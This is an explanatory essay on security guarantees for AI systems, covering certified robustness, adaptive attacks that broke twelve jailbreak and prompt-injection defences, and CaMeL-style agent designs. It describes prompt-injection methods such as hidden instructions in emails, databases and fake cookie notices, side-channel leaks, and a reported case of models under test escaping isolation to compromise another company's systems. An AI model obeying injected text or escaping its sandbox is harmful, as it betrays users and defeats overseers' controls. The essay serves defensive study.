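The formula describes a worst case in which every picture on one side of a flat boundary gets label A, and ours is on that side at a distance d from the boundary. A noisy copy gets another label only if the noise pushes it at least d toward the boundary. This happens 1% of the time if d is 2.326 standard deviations, which is 2.326 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. An attacker must move the picture to the boundary before the other label can win. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement with the same probabilities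 lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it from samples. For example, if 688 noisy copies all get label A, the user can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. The guarantee therefore has a small, known chance of error.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size if the user has enough computing power for the extra runs. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49% of the pictures, the classifier was correct and certified against changes smaller than 0.5. More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

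### Attackers who go further than R

The distance in the formula is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the picture, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Real attackers can easily exceed 1.16:

| Change to a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels | Distance |
|---|---|
| Turn one black pixel white | 1.73 |
| Brighten every pixel by one step out of 255 | 1.52 |
| Cover a black square of 20 × 20 pixels with a white sticker | 34.6 |

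Most people wouldn't notice the first two changes. The classifier may still get all three pictures right, but the theorem no longer promises it.

A robustness certificate can apply even to a wrong label, because it guarantees that the label is stable under small changes to the input, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered picture. If the attacker changes the picture enough, the classifier can mislabel it and still certify the result.

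*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that cover regions of other shapes, but attackers can still make changes that fall outside those regions. The limit R makes the mathematics work, but nothing enforces it the way hardware enforces the boundaries in seL4, so someone with a sticker can change a picture by more than R.

### From pictures to sentences

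For text, even deciding which inputs a guarantee should cover is hard. One test in the 2026 competition concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and another concerns medical questions. The researchers used a language model to turn each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. They then asked whether a small network gives the right label to every point in the box.

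The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the boxes. A counterexample inside a box may not correspond to any sentence.

There are too many possible texts to check each one directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only feed in text and read the output may have to try every possible text. To avoid this, the verifier needs a domain with a structure it can reason about, such as all the texts that follow a certain grammar.

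Even a perfect verifier needs an exact specification to check against, and "harmful output" doesn't have one. An explanation of which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could keep a reader safe, but it could also help someone make the gas deliberately. Whether the explanation is harmful depends on who is asking, what they intend and what they could find out elsewhere, which can't be determined from the text.

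### Twelve defences and adaptive attacks

Without a proof, developers have to rely on failed attacks as evidence of security, as the users of AES mostly do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable this evidence was for twelve published defences of language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them.

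Most of the defences had blocked almost all attacks in their original tests, but those tests usually relied on fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose methods. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Their programs proposed texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to write new attempts. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

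| Kind of defence | Number | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3 | Extra text tells the model what to obey or refuse | Over 95% |
| Training | 3 | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | A second model looks for suspicious text | Over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks | 2 | A secret test detects whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for one, every case for the other |

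One of the trained models let through 2% of attacks in a standard test and 96% under the adaptive attack. When the researchers tested their search program and human participants on the same tasks, the program succeeded on 69% of them and the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

The defences with hidden checks illustrate Kerckhoffs's principle. The attack on one of them, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% of the time when they did. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but an attacker could learn how the defence worked by reading the paper.

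These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. The attackers also had generous resources, and in some cases could see a filter's confidence score, which might be hidden from an ordinary user. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers. Any defence published since 2025 should also be judged by whether someone with time and skill has attacked it while knowing how it works.

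These defences would have failed even with an exact specification. In tests of one, StruQ, the attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Anyone could check whether it had done so, and the attack succeeded every time. Like SIKE, StruQ had no argument covering everything an attacker could try.

When an attack aims to cause harm, it can be hard even to tell whether it worked. Researchers often use another AI model to judge the output, but text can fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

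### The comparison with cryptography

Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's lead authors, later co-wrote the attack on seven-round AES, so he has experience attacking systems in both fields. He and his colleagues note that cryptographers define security against every attacker within a stated limit on computing power, while researchers who defend language models often test against a few particular attacks. The two fields also use very different amounts of computation. If a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, the defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense, even if the attack is too expensive for most people.

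Some researchers think defending language models has more in common with ordinary computer security, where experts tailor each attack to its target, than with earlier research on image classifiers. That research had clear definitions, and simple programs broke the defences better than people could. In 2025, skilled people were still better than programs at breaking the defences of language models.

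AES has spare rounds as a security margin, and nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working even against several filters combined, so adding another filter doesn't protect a model the way an extra round protects AES.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to give AI systems the kind of guarantee that the twelve defences lacked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts:

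- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

For ACAS Xu, the world model could be equations for how two aircraft move, and the specification could be that the aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other. The verifier would have to check the network and the equations together, which would extend the proof from the network giving good advice to the aircraft not colliding.

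The world model can leave out details that don't affect the specification. Where the facts are uncertain, it should allow for more possibilities than can really occur. For instance, an engineer who doesn't know the wind speed can let it take any value up to that of a hurricane.

The main objection is that a proof applies to the model and not to the world. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that formal methods would at best give guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the physical world. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. The chance of harm is at most

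P(failure if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

If the verifier limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the total can still be about 1%, and better proofs can't reduce it.

Supporters can argue that every guarantee has this weakness, including seL4's, and that a written world model at least gives critics something to check. That argument is good for an aircraft but much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to predict what people do after reading its answers. Predicting this is a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense, and nobody knows how to find a conservative limit for it that still lets the assistant be useful.

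Progress has been uneven. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among its research goals, but says formally guaranteed world models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents agents that learn verifiable world models as a vision, though it cites early results, including learned models whose error researchers can measure. Verification has advanced faster. AI agents wrote the huge Signal proof in four weeks, but that proof concerned a program with a well-understood purpose.

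The Singapore document also suggests avoiding the problem by having an AI system turn part of what it has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. This works only for knowledge that can be written down. For example, a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that captures how she recognises her mother's face.

### Which properties each example has

| Property | ACAS Xu networks | Smoothed image classifier | Language-model defences | Guaranteed Safe AI, as proposed |
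|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guarantee | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Required |
| Limits on access | Five numbers | A distance that nobody enforces | Any text | Set by the world model |
| Small, fixed mechanism | Yes | Not needed | No | Not required |
| Inputs covered by analysis | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, within R | No | Required |
| No human judgement while running | Yes | Yes | No, because clever wording can sway the model | Depends on the specification |
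| Checkable, lasting assumptions | Mostly | No | No | Hard for broad uses |
| Margin for unknown attacks | Little | None beyond R | None that anyone can measure | Possible, with a cautious world model |
| Recognisable, rewarded breaks | Yes, in competitions | Recognisable | Only for some goals | Depends on the specification |

The entry on human judgement applies to a language model even though the model runs without a person in the loop. Unlike the seL4 kernel, which is also a program, a language model responds to wording much as a person does, so an attacker can try an excuse or a false identity on it.

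The ACAS Xu networks have nearly all of these properties because their task is very narrow. Language models lack both an analysis of all inputs and a margin, and no system in the earlier comparison held for long without at least one of the two. Several of the researchers who broke the twelve defences have therefore also worked on a different approach, which assumes that an attacker may fool the model and uses ordinary software to limit what the model can do.

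## Systems built around an AI model

Ordinary software can guarantee some things even if the AI model inside it is untrusted. An attacker who completely took over the confined picture converter could still only choose which picture came out. Designers of a system built around a language model can likewise assume that an attacker can make the model write anything, and limit what the rest of the software does with that output.

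Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. A successful injection makes a chatbot write something wrong, but it might make an agent send money to the attacker.

### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design that divides an agent's work between two models and an ordinary program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker who wrote that email could tell the assistant to forward the whole inbox to the attacker's address and claim that this address is Bob's.

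1. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the latest email, ask the other model for Bob's address, and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The second model, the reader, reads the email. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. Even if the attacker's text takes over the reader completely, the reader can't forward the inbox. But it can return the attacker's address.
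4. The interpreter labels this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. The address fails the check, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. By itself, the split stops an attacker from adding actions but not from changing the address, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies. Its designers call the labels capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, whereas a capability in seL4 is a token that grants access.

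The guarantee about actions has a very short argument behind it. The planner sees only the request, so

program = P(request)

CaMeL's program doesn't depend on the email, so an attacker can't add a step to it however cleverly they write the email, just as software can't send data backwards through a data diode. The recipient's address does depend on the email, so CaMeL relies on the policy to check it.

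### Results and cost

AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, chat, banking and travel, and 629 cases in which an attacker tries to interfere. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The defended agent processed about 2.8 times as much text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67% instead of 77%, perhaps from an earlier version of the results.

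CaMeL can reduce task completion much more with a weaker model. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with a small model and no attacks, and it completed 49. It blocked at least 17 harmless plans because they broke a policy. AgentDojo's tasks may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that several defences reduced task completion far more when the tasks were more realistic and changed along the way.

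AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and most of the twelve defences that adaptive attacks later broke had done well on tests of that kind. The argument about the planner is better evidence for CaMeL because it covers every possible email. Still, the interpreter could contain mistakes that only a determined attacker would find.

Narisetty and colleagues write that nobody has systematically run adaptive attacks against designs like CaMeL. They tried one on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, written to exploit the way Progent updates its rules, succeeded 2.6% of the time. Since it did worse than the standard attacks, it was probably not a strong attack. The researchers also used a weak model and only 24 tasks, and their company is building its own tools for securing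 agents.

### What CaMeL leaves out

CaMeL's threat model assumes that the attacker can't influence the user's request. If someone tricks the user into pasting malicious text into the request, the planner will read it.

CaMeL also doesn't prevent every side channel. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. If the number is 7, the website receives seven identical requests. None of them contains the secret, so a policy that checks each request allows them all, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them. A program that stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition also leaks one bit. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system.

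Someone also has to write a policy for every tool, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison quotes the designers as saying that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved".

CaMeL's trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the policies and whatever assigns the initial labels. If a programmer forgets to label a source as untrusted, the guarantee fails for all data from that source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reduces the risk of a flawed interpreter by providing one with machine-checked security theorems. Its main theorem, much like seL4's confidentiality theorem, limits how information can flow between data with different labels. It does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

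### Agents that give each other tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their example, an attacker has hidden an instruction in a database. A coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from the database agent, then asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague.

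The first two agents treat the database's contents as untrusted data. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats requests as trusted. The planner reads the instruction hidden in the summary and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. KRACK, an attack on WPA2 Wi-Fi, exploited a similar gap between two sound security proofs, one for the handshake that sets up the keys and one for the encryption protocol that uses them.

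Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the design by sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The researchers tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. The attacks were again a fixed set, and one model resisted all of them without any defence.

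In a separate test of ordinary work, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. This loss may shrink as models get better at planning. The repair reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average.

### Planning without seeing the screen

Many agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many situations in advance. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen.

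An agent's plan might include closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and when the agent clicks to close it, the attacker's website opens. The attacker has decided which step runs and where the click lands without adding a step to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

A policy that forbids payments to strangers is hard to enforce by checking clicks, because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the network requests that clicks produce. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content in an otherwise valid request.

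CaMeL's planner writes its whole program in advance, so other software can also inspect the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which turns the program into a map of possible steps and checks every path against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". It caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote as a test, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this result mainly shows that the two kinds of check complement each other.

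### Proving that a restriction works

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to prove or refute the security of 25 small example agents. Each agent follows a fixed plan, and a program called a monitor allows or denies every tool call. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the imaginary one wouldn't also reveal.

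For example, Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar through a prompt injection gains nothing, because asking for a meeting would have worked too. But if an injection makes the assistant send a password-reset code, the assistant is insecure, because it would never have sent the code in response to an ordinary request.

In Dongol's main theorem, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The agent is then secure whatever the attacker writes, assuming that each injection triggers only one tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. If the monitor waits until the agent has read both an untrusted email and a secret, the attacker may get a message out first. The drawback of withdrawing tools this early is that an assistant without its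 email tool can't answer the message it has just read.

A less drastic option is to let Alice approve the exact text of each reply. If an injection tries to send a secret before the planned reply, the monitor blocks the message unless the secret is identical to the approved text. In that case, the message goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing new, but one who can also time them learns whether the secret matches the reply.

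Dongol states which of these attackers each result covers, so the threat model is fully enumerated. But the examples are deliberately tiny, and the proofs describe models of agents, not finished products.

### Proof checking

The AI system most similar to those that held is one in which a model writes proofs and a small program checks them. To prove that 91 is not prime, for example, the model can give two smaller whole numbers whose product is 91. The checker multiplies the numbers, so it would reject 7 × 12, which is 84, and accept 7 × 13. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the numbers, and an attempt to deceive the checker wouldn't change it.

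Lean's kernel does the same for much longer proofs. Its interface is narrow, since it takes a proposed proof and either accepts or rejects it.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains why tests can't establish security. A single valid proof shows that a proof exists, just as 7 × 13 shows that 91 isn't prime, but no number of failed attacks shows that a program has no exploitable flaw. A better model will find proofs and flaws sooner, but they may still exist when it finds none. Developers can get around this by stating the absence of flaws as a theorem and having the model look for a proof, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof Code.

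*Keel* is a verified checker whose developers used two AI systems, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, to help write the program and its proofs. Lean checks every proof, so the developers don't rely on either AI system to get the proofs right.

### What a checker can't check

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel checks proofs but not whether a theorem says what its writers meant. One of the defects described in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* is a theorem of this form:

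if x < 0 and x > 0, then P(x)

No number is both negative and positive, so the theorem is true for any P. If P were "this program is secure", a model could prove the theorem without examining the program. Someone has to read the statement and notice that its conditions contradict each other.

People don't always do this reading before publication. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 720 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics, many with Lean proofs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, the catalogue of formal statements listed its review status as unchecked.

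The checker and the tools around it can also have bugs, as Lean did. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that was missing one step but passed because of a bug in an older version of Lean. The researchers caught it with an audit that looks for such proofs.

Someone has to choose which theorem to prove. A bank could prove that its payment program never overwrites memory, and the program could still pay the wrong person. If the same model chooses the theorem and writes the proof, the proof checker won't catch a theorem that is true but irrelevant.

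### Answers in free text

Proof checking works only if software can decide whether an answer is acceptable. Most of what an assistant writes is prose for people to read, and no specification covers what they will believe or do after reading it.

A user might ask a CaMeL assistant to summarise a document that contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. Tallam and Miller point out that the summary may repeat this line and the user may follow it. The assistant never tries to send the file, so no policy stops the transfer. An attacker could also make the summary leave out an important warning. The interpreter can label the summary as untrusted, but it can't detect whether the summary is misleading. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes this kind of harm.

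Designers can avoid part of the problem by restricting the form of the answer, as the engineers of DARPA's quadcopter did with its camera software. If an assistant answers only with a date or one of three fixed replies, designers can work out what the worst possible answer would do, which they can't do for a page of advice because its effect depends on what the reader already knows and wants.

Tallam and Miller suggest having another model screen each answer, and cite accuracy above 90% on a standard language test. That result is weak evidence that the screening model would withstand an attacker trying to fool it, since the twelve broken defences included filters.

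### Agents with open-ended access

An open-ended agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It may browse the web, write and run code, and contact people. It has no fixed plan for an interpreter to enforce, so Dongol excludes such agents.

The security of a system built around an AI model depends largely on how well the model resists attacks, and attackers can try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers using prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may do better, but an attack that rarely works on the first attempt can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying.

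Developers can still run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what its programs can reach. If the agent has no network connection, a guarantee can cover any code it writes. But most useful work needs more access. A web connection lets the agent reach other people's computers, which have their own flaws, and a person who trusts the agent may do something for it that the sandbox would have blocked.

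OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. Testing a sandbox beforehand can't rule out such an escape.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers whose designs trade generality for security by deliberately keeping agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". This may matter little to a company that wants an assistant to sort invoices, but a company that wants a general substitute for an employee would lose most of what it is paying for.

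The table compares five uses of AI against the eight properties. The small network is one of the verified ACAS Xu networks for drones, and the restricted assistant is a single agent built like CaMeL.

| Property | Verified small network | Proof generator with a checker | Restricted assistant | Chatbot | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guarantee | Yes | Yes, for the stated theorem | Yes, for actions but not for text | Seldom | Seldom |
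| Limits on access | Five numbers | A proposed proof | Untrusted text, but not the user's request | Any text | Any text, plus networks, code and people |
| Small, fixed mechanism | Yes | Yes, the checker | Partly, the interpreter and its policies | No | No |
| Inputs covered by analysis | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes, if the checker is correct | For the choice of actions, but not for side channels | No | No |
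| No human judgement while running | Yes | Yes, once people have chosen the theorem | Only if users don't have to approve actions | No | No |
| Checkable, lasting assumptions | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, because labels and policies need upkeep | No | No |
| Margin for unknown attacks | Little | Little, though a second checker helps | Little | None that anyone can measure | None that anyone can measure |
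| Recognisable, rewarded breaks | Yes, in competitions | Recognisable, as a proof of something false | Recognisable, as a forbidden action | Only for some goals | Only for some goals |
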